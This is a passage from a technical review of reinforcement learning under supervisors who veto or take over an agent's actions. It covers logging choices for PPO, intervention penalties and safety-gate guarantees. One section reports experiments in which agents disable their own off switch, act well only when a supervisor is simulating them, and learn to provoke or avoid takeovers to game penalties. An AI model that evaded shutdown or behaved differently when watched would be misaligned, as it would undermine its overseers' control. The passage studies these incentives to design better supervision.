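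The designer can estimate the missing term without knowing $v$, because $\nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(s)$ equals the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a')$ over the proposals that the supervisor rejects in that state. If the log contains the rejected proposal, applying the ordinary policy-gradient formula to it gives the right answer on average.

### Three ways to record a vetoed step

The two derivations lead to different advice about the training data. The designer can log the proposed action and treat the supervisor as part of the environment. For the agent, steering at a pillar then leads to a sudden swerve, a penalty and a safe position on the other side. The logged action comes from the agent's own policy, so PPO's formula and its probability ratio apply unchanged. Alternatively, the designer can log the executed action as if the agent had chosen it, or mask the step.

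In a one-step example, the agent proposes a risky action with probability $p = 0.2$ and a safe action otherwise. The supervisor always replaces the risky action with the safe one, so the reward is always 1, but each veto adds a penalty of 5. The expected reward after penalties is $1 - 5p$. Its true gradient with respect to $p$ is $-5$, so the agent should propose the risky action less often.

The policy-gradient formula uses the derivative of each action's log-probability with respect to $p$, which is $1/p = 5$ for the risky action and $-1/(1-p) = -1.25$ for the safe one. The algorithm also subtracts a baseline, the critic's estimate of the expected reward, from each reward to get the advantage. The correct baseline is $1 - 5 \times 0.2 = 0$, so the advantage is $-4$ on vetoed steps and $+1$ on the rest.

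- **Logging the proposed action** gives $0.2 \times (-4) \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1 \times (-1.25) = -5$, the true gradient.
- **Logging the executed action** gives 0. Every record now shows the safe action, and the advantages average to $0.2 \times (-4) + 0.8 \times 1 = 0$.
- **Masking** gives $0.8 \times 1 \times (-1.25) = -1$. The direction is right, but the update is a fifth of its proper size. The missing $-4$ is the veto term.

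If the critic still predicts a reward of 1, as it would after training without penalties, the advantage becomes $-5$ on vetoed steps and 0 on the others.

| What the log holds for a vetoed step | Gradient with baseline 0 | Gradient with baseline 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −5 | −5 |
| Executed action | 0 | +1.25 |
| Nothing (masked) | −1 | 0 |

When the log contains the executed actions, the penalty falls on the safe action, as with the drone that learned to avoid turning left. The gradient is now positive, so the update raises the probability of the risky action. The agent learns nothing from masking with this baseline. Logging the proposed action is the only option whose result doesn't depend on the baseline, which matters because a critic is always somewhat wrong during training.

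Real corrections cause another problem when executed actions are logged for PPO. Suppose the policy samples a tilt angle from a bell curve, and the supervisor chooses a tilt three standard deviations from the centre. The old policy gave that tilt a very low probability, so a small change in the policy changes the ratio a lot. If the step has a positive advantage, the ratio reaches the usual limit of 1.2 after the centre moves only 0.06 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for a tilt one standard deviation away. PPO therefore stops learning soonest from the corrections that differ most from what the agent would have done.

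Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) compared the recording choices experimentally in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their supervisor was an automatic filter that checked each proposed action against a mathematical model of the system. In one task, a simulated quadrotor had to hold its position in a vertical plane despite random disturbances, and the filter replaced unsafe actions with randomly chosen safe ones. Logging the executed action clearly reduced performance with both the continuous and discrete versions of PPO, each trained ten times.

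The effect also appeared in some tests on a simpler pendulum-balancing task, where the filter moved unsafe actions to the nearest safe one. After agents were trained with discrete PPO, the filter still had to change 28% of their actions if the training log recorded executed actions, compared with 3% if it recorded proposed actions and none if it recorded proposed actions with a penalty. However, the results varied a lot between episodes, and with random replacement the pendulum agents needed almost no corrections whichever action was logged.

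Averaged over five algorithms on the quadrotor, the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. Krasowski and colleagues recommend this combination where possible, and would log executed actions only with off-policy methods. Of the 17 general-purpose methods in their survey that replace or adjust unsafe actions, six log the proposed action with a penalty, five log it without one, and two log the executed action. (The others use a special algorithm, intervene only after training, or have no entry.)

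Some designers treat an automatic filter as the last layer of the policy rather than as part of the environment. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* that the two views produce identical parameter updates if the policy is stochastic and the algorithm estimates advantages in the way PPO usually does. That estimate uses rewards and state values, so it is the same whether the designer counts the proposed or the executed action as the policy's action. The other factor in the update is the log-probability of the proposed action under both views. The proof covers filters that pick the nearest safe action, but it doesn't cover PPO's own modifications, such as clipping.

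Markgraf and colleagues also explain why logging the proposed action is not enough. Their filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, so they all lead to the same next state and reward, and the agent can't learn which were nearly safe and which were very dangerous. In the one-step example, removing the penalty makes the reward 1 whatever the agent proposes. The true gradient is then 0, and a perfectly trained agent would never stop proposing the risky action. The size of the penalty and the steps on which to apply it are a separate design question.

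Logging proposed actions has practical limits with human supervisors. The algorithm has to compute the network's proposed action even while the supervisor is flying, and Wang and colleagues' algorithm, for example, doesn't. The supervisor also has to behave fairly consistently, because the agent's environment changes if the person becomes tired or more trusting. This affects PPO less than methods that keep old data.

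During a long takeover, the network's proposals after the onset usually have no effect. Including them adds noise but does no systematic harm, since the algorithm reinforces or penalizes actions that had no consequences. If the supervisor reacted to a specific proposal, a sensible compromise is to log that proposal at the onset and mask the rest of the takeover.

### What the agent learns about its supervisor

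If the supervisor is part of the environment, the agent learns how the supervisor behaves and can use this knowledge in ways the designer doesn't want. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies this in two small grid worlds. In one, a supervisor may freeze the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its own off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but most of its movements then become random, which makes the goal harder to reach.

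Q-learning, an off-policy method, learned from executed actions and ignored the possibility that something might change its actions later. It left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. An evolution strategy, which tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if its log held the actions as they were before the change. The designer can therefore decide which kinds of interference the agent takes into account by choosing which actions to log.

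The experiments did not include PPO. But PPO with proposed actions in the log maximises the total reward under supervision, as the evolution strategy does, so it should have the same incentive to use any available means to avoid being stopped. Masking doesn't remove this incentive, because penalties and lost rewards still affect the updates for earlier steps. Logging executed actions doesn't reliably remove it either. Q-learning can ignore the supervisor because its update assumes that the agent will take the best available action at the next step, even if the supervisor chooses a different one. PPO's update doesn't make this assumption, and the one-step example shows that it can go wrong.

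In a third experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task. The evolution strategy found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited a flaw in the reward during the real task. The Q-learning agent tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it. It received less reward, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it may be the better agent to have because its fault was visible. Anyone who chooses a recording method to improve learning is also choosing how much the agent adapts to its supervisor, even if the agent is a drone with no obvious way to deceive the person holding the remote control.

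### The imitation term

Masking leaves the policy untrained in states where the supervisor always takes over. For example, if this happens within half a metre of a pillar, every step in that zone has $g_t = 1$ and the policy receives no gradient there, so its output depends on how it generalises from other states. This causes no trouble while the supervisor is present, but without the supervisor the drone may occasionally drift into the zone and behave badly.

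Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*. They analyze a fixed supervisor policy that takes over in only some states, and find that the update again reduces to the ordinary policy gradient on the agent's own steps. They give this as a reason to avoid policy-gradient methods when a supervisor's actions contain useful guidance, and build their own algorithm on an off-policy method.

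The analysis holds for a supervisor that replaces the agent's action completely. It does not quite fit the robot-control experiments in the same paper, where the supervisor is a language model that writes simple control rules. Those rules add a correction to the agent's action, so the executed action still depends on the agent's proposal. The supervisor's part of the mixed policy therefore has a gradient, and a policy-gradient method could learn from the corrected steps if it logged the proposals.

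For complete replacement, Ma and colleagues call an added imitation loss the common remedy and credit it to Wang and colleagues. On steps under the supervisor's control, the algorithm moves the policy's average action towards the supervisor's action. The combined PPO objective, which the algorithm maximises, is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\Bigg[\sum_{g_t=0} \rho_t \hat A_t \;-\; \alpha \sum_{g_t=1} \big(a_t^{\text{supervisor}} - \mu_\theta(s_t)\big)^2 \;-\; \beta \sum_{g_t=0} \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Bigg].$$

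The sum over $\rho_t \hat A_t$ is the masked policy-gradient part, with PPO's usual probability ratio. The squared difference is the imitation term, where $\mu_\theta(s)$ is the centre of the bell curve from which the policy draws its action. The weight $\alpha$ was 2 in the experiments. The KL term measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It takes the place of clipping, and the algorithm adjusts $\beta$ during training to keep the distance near a target. (In an earlier formula in the paper, the imitation term has the wrong sign, which would train the policy to differ from the supervisor. The PPO version has the right one.)

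Before an intervention, the drone learns from the policy-gradient term to avoid states where the supervisor would have to step in, and during an intervention it learns from the imitation term how to recover from them. The KL term covers only the drone's own steps, so no term directly limits how far one update can move the policy in states where the supervisor is in control.

The imitation term also doesn't depend on rewards, so it trains the policy to copy poor corrections as closely as good ones, and the *Q-OIL* study found that human corrections can be quite poor. Conflicting corrections are another risk. If people steer left around a pillar half the time and right the other half, the squared error is minimised by the average action, which is to fly straight at the pillar.

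### The drone experiment in simulation

Wang and colleagues tested the method in a simulated area of 10 by 10 metres, which the drone had to cross without hitting walls or buckets. They placed the obstacles at random to create 100 scenes, 90 for training and 10 for testing. The network received the last two and a half seconds of observations. The reward was highest when the drone flew towards the goal at 0.2 metres per second, and the agent received a penalty of 5 for every step under the supervisor's control.

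The supervisor was a program. A route planner with full knowledge of the map chose the corrections, and a classifier decided when to take over. The classifier had been trained on 50,000 frames in which people used a keyboard to keep an imperfectly trained drone safe. This simulated supervisor prevented about 95% of collisions. The researchers deleted the episodes with the remaining 5% from the training data so that the agent would learn only from interventions. Those collisions still happened during training, and with a real drone they would have been crashes.

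The comparison included three other methods. One network was trained to imitate a million frames of the supervisor's flying. Another used DAgger, in which the agent flies, the supervisor's program labels each state with the action it would have taken, and the network trains on all the labels collected so far. A third agent learned with ordinary PPO, without a supervisor, and received a penalty of 25 for each collision. Every method had up to one million frames.

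For the main test, the researchers removed the supervisor and counted collisions in the ten test scenes, averaged over the last five evaluations.

| Training method | Test flights ending in a collision |
|---|---|
| Copying the supervisor's flights | 40% |
| DAgger | 24% |
| Ordinary PPO | 22.5% |
| Masking and penalty, no imitation | 42% |
| Masking and penalty, with imitation | 0% |

The version without imitation performed acceptably while the supervisor could step in, but on its own it crashed more often than any other agent. This is expected given the gap in the masked gradient. The policy had learned to avoid most dangerous situations, but it had no training in what to do when it got into one.

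The agent trained with the full method also kept a greater distance from obstacles, while the ordinary PPO agent took riskier paths for higher rewards. In one test scene with a dead end, the PPO agent stopped and stayed there, but the DAgger and full-method agents found a way out. With the supervisor present, the full method's intervention rate fell below 1% but never reached zero, partly because the simulated supervisor sometimes took over when the drone could have avoided the obstacle by itself.

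The 0% failure rate is imprecise because there were only ten test scenes, and repeated flights through the same scene add little information about new ones. If each scene counts as one independent trial, zero failures in ten is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The difference from the 42% failure rate without imitation is still convincing, but the difference from DAgger and PPO, at two or three scenes out of ten, is much less certain.

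It is also unclear how much the intervention penalty contributed. The full method combined the penalty with imitation of a planner that knew the whole map, which the ordinary PPO agent did not have. No group had the mask and the imitation term without the penalty. The closest comparison is DAgger, which learned from the same planner without a penalty, but it collected its data without interventions and used no rewards. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty was not enough without imitation, but it did not test whether removing the penalty from the full method would make a difference.

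### The trial with a real drone

Wang and colleagues then trained a real quadrotor, 38 centimetres across and weighing 1.6 kilograms, to fly between foam-board pillars. They started with the networks trained in simulation and fine-tuned them on 100,000 frames of human flying, nearly three hours' worth. The drone then began to learn under a person's supervision.

Each training round covered 5,000 frames, or about 20 flights, and the researchers occasionally rearranged the pillars. After every 20,000 frames, they tested the drone in two layouts it had not trained in. The share of time under human control fell substantially over training but stayed above the level in simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to noisy sensors, especially the depth images, and to a delay of up to 0.3 or 0.4 seconds between an observation and the resulting decision, which is three or four steps at ten decisions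 a second.

A person stayed at the controls throughout these tests because flying without a supervisor was too dangerous, so there are no real-world collision figures to compare with those from simulation. The trial shows that the method can run on a real drone and that the drone came to need less help, though a supervisor who grows more confident in the machine will also intervene less. The trial did not test whether the imitation term would have kept the real drone from crashing without a supervisor.

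## Penalising the agent for being stopped

Wang and colleagues penalised their simulated drone 5 points for every step under the supervisor's control. The penalty could instead be larger or smaller, apply only when a takeover begins, or depend on how wrong the agent's action was. These choices affect whether the agent learns to do the task safely, to get itself rescued, or to do nothing.

### Charging at the onset or on every step

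Suppose the penalty is 2.5 and a supervisor takes over for ten steps. The agent loses 2.5 if the designer applies the penalty only at the onset, but 25 if it applies on every supervised step, or 23.9 after discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$.

An onset penalty grows with the number of interventions, while a per-step penalty grows with the intervention rate. For a flight with fifty one-step corrections, the total penalty is 125 under either rule. For a flight with a single fifty-step takeover, it is still 125 under the per-step rule but only 2.5 under the onset rule.

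A penalty applied only at the start of a takeover therefore gives the agent little reason to avoid long ones. The agent receives a single penalty even if the supervisor flies the whole route. A per-step penalty discourages long takeovers, but it depends on the supervisor's habits as well as the agent's mistakes. A cautious supervisor who keeps the controls for twenty steps instead of ten doubles the penalty for the same error, and this variation adds noise to the policy gradient.

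### How large the penalty must be

A takeover can increase the agent's return. Suppose the supervisor finishes the task after taking over, and the resulting reward of 10 is credited to the agent in the log. When the agent completes an attempt by itself, it earns 4 on average. If $b$ is the total penalty for the takeover, being rescued gives the agent a higher return when $10 - b > 4$, or $b < 6$. For a ten-step takeover, the break-even penalty is 6 at the onset or 0.6 per step, ignoring discounting.

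A very large penalty can also make doing nothing the agent's best option, if doing nothing avoids interventions. Suppose standing still earns 0 and a real attempt at the task ends in a takeover half the time. The attempt is then worth $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (10 - b) = 7 - b/2$, which is less than 0 when $b > 14$.

| Total penalty per takeover | Provoking a takeover | Sincere attempt | Standing still | Best choice |
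|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.75 | 0 | Provoke a takeover |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Attempt the task |
| 25 | −15 | −5.5 | 0 | Stand still |

The agent attempts the task only if the total penalty for an intervention is between 6 and 14. A penalty of 2.5 is too small if it is applied once, when the intervention begins, and too large if it is applied on each of ten steps.

The upper limit on the penalty also changes during training. At first, nine in ten real attempts at the task might end in a takeover, in which case any penalty above about 10.4 makes standing still the best choice. When only one in ten ends in a takeover, the limit rises to 46. A penalty that suits a skilled agent can therefore stop a less trained one from attempting the task.

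The designer can also remove the incentive to be rescued by ending the agent's recorded trajectory at the onset of the intervention, with no further reward. A rescue is then worth 0 instead of 10, so the agent does better by making its own attempt, even without a penalty. Logging the proposed action or masking doesn't remove the incentive, because the return of the earlier steps still includes what the supervisor earned. Ending the record early can fail if the algorithm fills in the missing future with the critic's estimate, since a critic that learned under supervision may still include the 10. If the agent normally loses points on every step, ending the record early also gives it a reason to seek interventions, because they stop the losses.

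Setting the reward to zero only during the takeover is a weaker remedy, because the supervisor may hand back control in a position where success is easy. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026), which trains robot policies from the success or failure of whole episodes, credits the outcome only to the agent's steps after the intervention, so a successful rescue doesn't reinforce the mistake that made it necessary. The outcome doesn't penalise that mistake either, so the agent needs another signal to learn to avoid it.

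### HACO's graded penalty

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), the driving algorithm of Li and colleagues, makes the penalty depend on how far the agent's action was from the human's. HACO is an off-policy method, not a version of PPO, but its experiments tested different penalties with a real human. It works as follows:

1. A person watches a simulated car with hands on a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over. The log stores the agent's proposed action $a_n$, the human's action $a_h$ and a record of who was in control.
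2. At the onset of each takeover, the software computes a cost from the angle between the two actions, treated as vectors:
$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n^{\top} a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$
The cost is zero on every other step.
3. An intervention value function learns to predict the total future cost, in the same way that an ordinary value function predicts reward:
$$Q^{\text{int}}(s_t,a_t) = C(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\text{int}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$
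4. A second value function, $Q$, takes the place of a reward, since HACO uses none from the environment. Training raises its value for the human's actions and lowers it for the agent's actions that the human overrode.
5. The policy update favours actions with a high $Q - Q^{\text{int}}$, plus a bonus for keeping the policy varied.

The fraction in the cost formula is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, so the cost lies between 0 and 2. Suppose an action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, with braking as negative acceleration. If the agent accelerates straight ahead while the human brakes, the cost is 2. If both accelerate but steer in opposite directions, with steering and acceleration equally strong, the cost is 1. If the agent brakes gently and the human brakes hard, the cost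 is 0, even though braking harder could be necessary to stop the car in time.

PPO could also use a separate intervention value function, by training a second critic on the penalties and subtracting its advantages from the reward advantages. If both critics use the same discount factor, this gives the same gradient on average as subtracting the penalty from the reward. The second critic does let the designer monitor and weight the reward and the penalty separately.

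### What happened when the penalty changed

Li and colleagues trained HACO on 50 driving scenes and tested it without a human on 50 others. Training took 30,000 steps (about 50 minutes), and the human was in control for about 8,300 of those steps. Over three runs, the agents reached the destination in 83% of test drives. Ordinary PPO, which had no supervisor and received a penalty for collisions, reached the destination in 69% after a million training steps. It caused about 24,000 safety violations in training, compared with about 30 for HACO.

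In a second simulator, HACO and PPO both succeeded in 35% of test drives, HACO after 8,000 steps and PPO after 500,000. These comparisons test the whole method, including the human's demonstrations. The following ablations, in which the researchers changed one element at a time, give better evidence of the penalty's effect.

| Version | Test return | Safety violations per test drive | Test success |
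|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 349 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Less frequent, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Constant cost of 1 at each onset | 23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| No intervention cost | 85 | 1.07 | 0.00 |

Without an intervention cost, the agent drove straight at the edge of the road, which had made the human take over during training. With a constant cost, the agent stayed at its starting point. The break-even calculation predicts the first failure when the penalty is too small and the second when it is too large. The stationary car also had the fewest safety violations, so a low violation count alone is weak evidence that a penalty works.

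*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), a later driving study, adopts the same cost at the onset of an intervention and cites Li and colleagues as showing that it outperforms fixed penalties. This overstates the evidence, because Li and colleagues had limited human time and ran at least some of the ablations only once. A constant cost of 1 also differs from the graded cost in average size, since the graded cost is close to 0 whenever the two actions are similar, so a smaller constant might have worked.

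The full method also had the side effect of producing agents that drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. The human had usually slowed the car to rescue it.

### Grading by the size of the correction

With PPO, a graded penalty has a particular advantage when all of the agent's likely actions are unsafe. Because it grows with the distance from the safe region, it indicates which direction leads to safety, whereas a constant penalty lowers every sampled action's reward equally. Markgraf and colleagues similarly note that penalties used with automatic safety filters can steer the policy towards actions that are safe or close to safe.

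Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, used such a penalty to train PPO to fly a small quadrotor behind a safety filter. They subtracted

$$\alpha\,\lVert a^{\text{proposed}} - a^{\text{filtered}}\rVert^2$$

from the reward, so a correction twice as large cost four times as much. Unlike the cosine, this measure distinguishes gentle braking from hard braking. In their experiments, it gave the best results of the penalties they tried. The weight $\alpha$ still needs tuning, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a policy that always proposes safe actions.

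The result may not carry over to human supervisors. The filter makes the smallest change that keeps the quadrotor safe, so the size of the correction measures how unsafe the action was. A person doesn't calculate the smallest safe change. If a nervous supervisor steers the drone to the left of a pillar when it was about to pass safely on the right, the correction is large even though the danger was small. *Q-OIL* found a similar mismatch in robot manipulation, where the human corrections and the finished policy often solved the task in different ways, such as grasping an object from opposite sides, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time.

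### Late reactions and misplaced blame

People also react late, so the penalty often arrives when the agent is already doing something else. PPO's critic can correct for part of this delay. Suppose the penalty for a takeover is 5, and a bad turn raises the probability of a takeover from 10% to 90%. The expected penalty rises from 0.5 to 4.5 at the turn, and to 5 when the takeover comes. With an accurate critic and no discounting, the advantage is −4 for the bad turn and totals only −0.5 over the steps between the turn and the takeover.

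This fails if the agent has already corrected its mistake by the time the supervisor reacts. The drone looks safe again, so the critic predicts no penalty, and the agent is penalised almost the full −5 for the correction. Li and colleagues give this as the reason for HACO's graded cost, which is small when the agent's action resembles what the human does after taking over. A critic that receives the last few seconds of observations might also learn that a takeover often follows a recent mistake.

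Even a supervisor who intervenes promptly may not be reacting to the action proposed at the onset. *MILE* (2025), a model of when people intervene, assumes that they must decide before they see the robot's action, because robots can't easily show an action without carrying it out. It treats people as more likely to take over when their own preferred action seems much better than the one they expect from the robot. If this is right, a penalty on only the action proposed at the onset is applied to the wrong step.

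One remedy is to spread the penalty over several steps before the intervention. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) penalised a robot arm for its last three steps (about 0.4 seconds) before each takeover. The penalties were 0.018, 0.03 and 0.05, with the largest for the final step. They applied only to the first two takeovers of an episode, so that frequent interventions could not outweigh the reward of 10 for success.

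Iavorskaia and colleagues penalised the agent for human interventions and also trained it to imitate the human's corrections. On a peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. Removing the imitation instead left it with only 20% success. The largest possible penalty was about 0.2 per episode, far too small to discourage the agent from relying on rescue if it received full credit for the success that followed. The penalty may have helped mainly by showing the agent where its attempts were going wrong. They ran these ablations on a single task with an off-policy method.

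A fixed window can also label good actions as bad. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, tried labelling all 30 steps before an intervention as bad, and the resulting policies performed poorly. In their own method, the supervisor rates the delay after each intervention on a four-point scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened or is unavoidable. The software then compares short stretches of driving. If one stretch led to an intervention and a second did not, although the supervisor was at least as attentive during the second, the first probably contained more error. From many such comparisons, a network learns a cost for each action.

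In a simulated motorway task with human supervisors, 34% of drives with this method ended with the car crashing or leaving the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, which only imitates the corrections. The improvement at a simulated junction was much smaller, from 45% to 40%. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the supervisors' ratings with rougher labels, the method's failure rate on the motorway rose to 58%.

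In a separate test with a simulated humanoid and an automatic supervisor, HG-DAgger's average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,343 with long ones, even though the sets of corrections were equally large. All of this is imitation learning, but PPO could use a similar learned cost as a penalty.

*ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoid robots, applies the penalty later in the intervention. Operators who take over a humanoid often hesitate or pull its hands back while they adjust to its posture. The method applies a 500-point penalty at the end of this adjustment, the same as for a failed attempt. If the penalty came at the onset, the value function would score the hesitant movements as part of a good recovery. Because the penalty comes after them, they count as part of the failure. The timing matters most when the algorithm also learns from the human's steps.

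The agent can also learn to predict takeovers. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* trains a network to estimate the probability that the operator will be in control at the next step. The policy update subtracts this probability, but the value estimates leave it out because it describes the operator's habits rather than the cost of the task. This keeps those habits from affecting the value estimates of earlier states. However, the penalty then covers only the next step, whereas HACO's intervention value function also covers later takeovers.

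On a drawer-opening task, the human controlled 1.8% of recent steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% for a similar method without the predictive model. The robot then opened the drawer without help in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 15 of 20 for the other method. Each method had one training run, with the same operator. The predictive model also forecast the robot's motion, reward and failures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the takeover penalty.

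*Q-OIL* uses a bonus instead of a penalty, rewarding the steps under human control to draw the agent towards places where the human went. When the researchers used a single value function for the task reward and the bonus, the bonus also reinforced the actions that had led to the takeover, and performance fell as the bonus grew. They solved this by estimating future rewards with a separate value function that never receives the bonus.

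### A fixed penalty or a limit on interventions

The designer can set an acceptable number of interventions instead of choosing a penalty, and let a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ adjust the penalty, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) compared a fixed penalty for interventions with two kinds of limit on them. The roles are reversed here, because the agent is an assistant that overrides a simulated human player, and the designer wants to keep it from interfering too often. The players had to land a spacecraft or complete a level of *Super Mario Bros.*, and each had a built-in weakness, such as delayed or random actions.

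- **A fixed penalty** for each intervention usually gave the best scores with the fewest interventions. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the assistant achieved nearly optimal scores while overriding 21% of the player's actions. But the right penalty depended on the size of the game's rewards.
- **An adaptive penalty** used a target intervention rate $c$. After each step, $\lambda$ rose by $\eta_\lambda(1-c)$ if the assistant had intervened and fell by $\eta_\lambda c$ if it had not, where $\eta_\lambda$ is a step size. With a target of 10%, these changes balance when one step in ten is an intervention. In practice, the assistant intervened often whatever the target.
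- **A hard budget** capped the number of interventions per episode. The assistant could never exceed it, but it did very badly with the delayed player, whose games lasted longer and needed more help.

The adaptive penalty probably failed because of how the multiplier $\lambda$ changed during training. With a target of zero, for example, $\lambda$ never falls, so the penalty should eventually outweigh any reward the assistant gains from behaviour that triggers an intervention. Training may have ended before that happened.

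The hard budget doesn't work for a human supervisor protecting a learning agent. An assistant that has used up its budget can leave the player in control, but a supervisor who has used up theirs can't let the drone hit the pillar, so the only safe response is to stop the training run. An adaptive penalty avoids this problem because it changes how much the agent loses for being stopped and leaves the supervisor free to intervene.

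Updating $\lambda$ during training can be unstable, however. In the example with a break-even penalty of 6, the agent stops provoking takeovers once $\lambda$ passes 6. If interventions then fall below the limit, $\lambda$ drops back under 6 and the agent gains from provoking takeovers again. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated car under an automatic expert. They found the ordinary update for such a multiplier highly unstable with their off-policy algorithm.

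The ordinary update adds up past violations of the limit, so it keeps raising the penalty until the number of interventions has fallen below the limit. Peng and colleagues added two terms, one for the size of the current violation and one for how fast it is changing. The combination is called a PID controller, which a thermostat can use to avoid overshooting the target temperature. They report that it made learning more stable and less sensitive to its settings. The designer still has to choose the limit, and if it is too strict for an untrained agent, the penalty can still climb until standing still becomes the agent's best choice.

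The multiplier also needs tuning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) used PPO with penalties for breaking task rules, not for takeovers. It tried six values between 0.1 and 1 for the fixed penalty, while the Lagrangian version required a search over both the limit and the multiplier's step size. *BEE* (2026), a method for training robots with human corrections, lets the multiplier vary from state to state, but it limits how far the policy departs from the corrections, not how often the human intervenes.

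A fixed penalty can replace an outright ban on unsafe actions only under certain conditions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) proves a sufficient size for a penalty on unsafe actions that are actually carried out:

$$\lambda_{\text{viol}} > \frac{c_{\text{ask}} + c_{\text{over}}}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}.$$

Here $c_{\text{ask}}$ and $c_{\text{over}}$ are the costs of asking for help and of human oversight at each step, and $\eta$ is a lower bound on the probability that an unsafe policy commits a violation. If the costs sum to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty must exceed 2,000 when every unsafe policy has at least a 5% chance of a violation, and 100,000 when some have only a 0.1% chance. The formula also depends on training finding the best possible policy. A penalty that large would make the policy gradient very noisy, because a single rare violation would dominate the gradient estimate from any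 batch that contained it.

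## Whether the policy stays safe once the supervisor leaves

A penalty can teach an agent to trigger fewer interventions, but the designer usually wants a policy that causes no harm when nobody is watching. A simple argument connects the two. Imagine that a trained drone makes the same flight twice, once with a supervisor and once without, with identical gusts of wind and identical random choices. The two flights are the same until the supervisor first intervenes. If the drone crashes alone, then with a supervisor it would either have crashed as well or triggered an intervention. Therefore

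$$P(\text{crash alone}) \le P(\text{crash under supervision}) + P(\text{at least one intervention}).$$

Both terms on the right must be small. If the supervisor overlooks a danger, the drone can run into it during training and afterwards without any intervention. The last term counts flights, not time steps. In flights of 250 steps, an intervention rate of 1% per time step can mean a brief takeover on every flight, which makes the inequality useless.

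### A gate that compares risks

Wagener and colleagues built an algorithm, SAILR, that keeps both terms small under stated conditions. Its automatic gate needs a backup policy $\mu$, such as braking until the robot stands still. It also needs a function $\bar Q(s,a)$ that estimates the risk of ending in an unsafe state if the agent takes action $a$ now and the backup policy acts from then on. (The risk is a discounted probability, so a distant failure counts for less than an immediate one.) The gate blocks an action when

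$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

where $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ is the risk of handing over to the backup at once and $\eta$ is a threshold.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.05. If a turn carries a risk of 0.12 and braking a risk of 0.03, the difference is 0.09, which exceeds $\eta$, so the gate blocks the turn. If both risks are 0.9 because the drone has lost a rotor, the difference is zero and the gate allows the turn. A gate based on absolute risk would block every action in that situation, even though the backup policy couldn't help.

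When the gate triggers, the backup policy takes over, but its steps are left out of the learner's data, so the agent gets no reward for them. The log records the agent's proposed action with a penalty and marks the episode as finished. The learner therefore faces an ordinary task in which some actions end the episode with a penalty, and PPO can solve it unchanged, without a Lagrange multiplier to tune. Wagener and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that ending an episode early never increases the return, and that unsafe states are permanent and give no reward.

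### The two guarantees

With a penalty of 1, Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained policy $\hat\pi$, running without the gate, satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P_G(\pi^*) + \varepsilon,$$

$$\bar V^{\hat\pi} \le \bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon.$$

The first line limits the loss of performance and the second the risk of failure. The terms are:

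- $V^{\hat\pi}$ is the expected return of the trained policy, and $V^{\pi^*}$ that of any policy the designer wants to compare it with, usually the best safe one.
- $P_G(\pi^*)$ is the probability that the comparison policy would trigger the gate, averaged over runs of different lengths, with less weight on long ones.
- $\varepsilon$ is the optimisation error: how far the trained policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the modified task, where interventions end the episode.
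- $\bar V^{\hat\pi}$ is the trained policy's probability of failure, with the same weighting.
- $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the starting states $d_0$.
- $\sigma$ measures how optimistic the risk estimate can be. It is the most by which the estimate for any action can fall short of the average estimate one step later.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger the gate with probability 0.01, the performance bound limits the loss to $200 \times 0.01 = 2$, plus the optimisation error.

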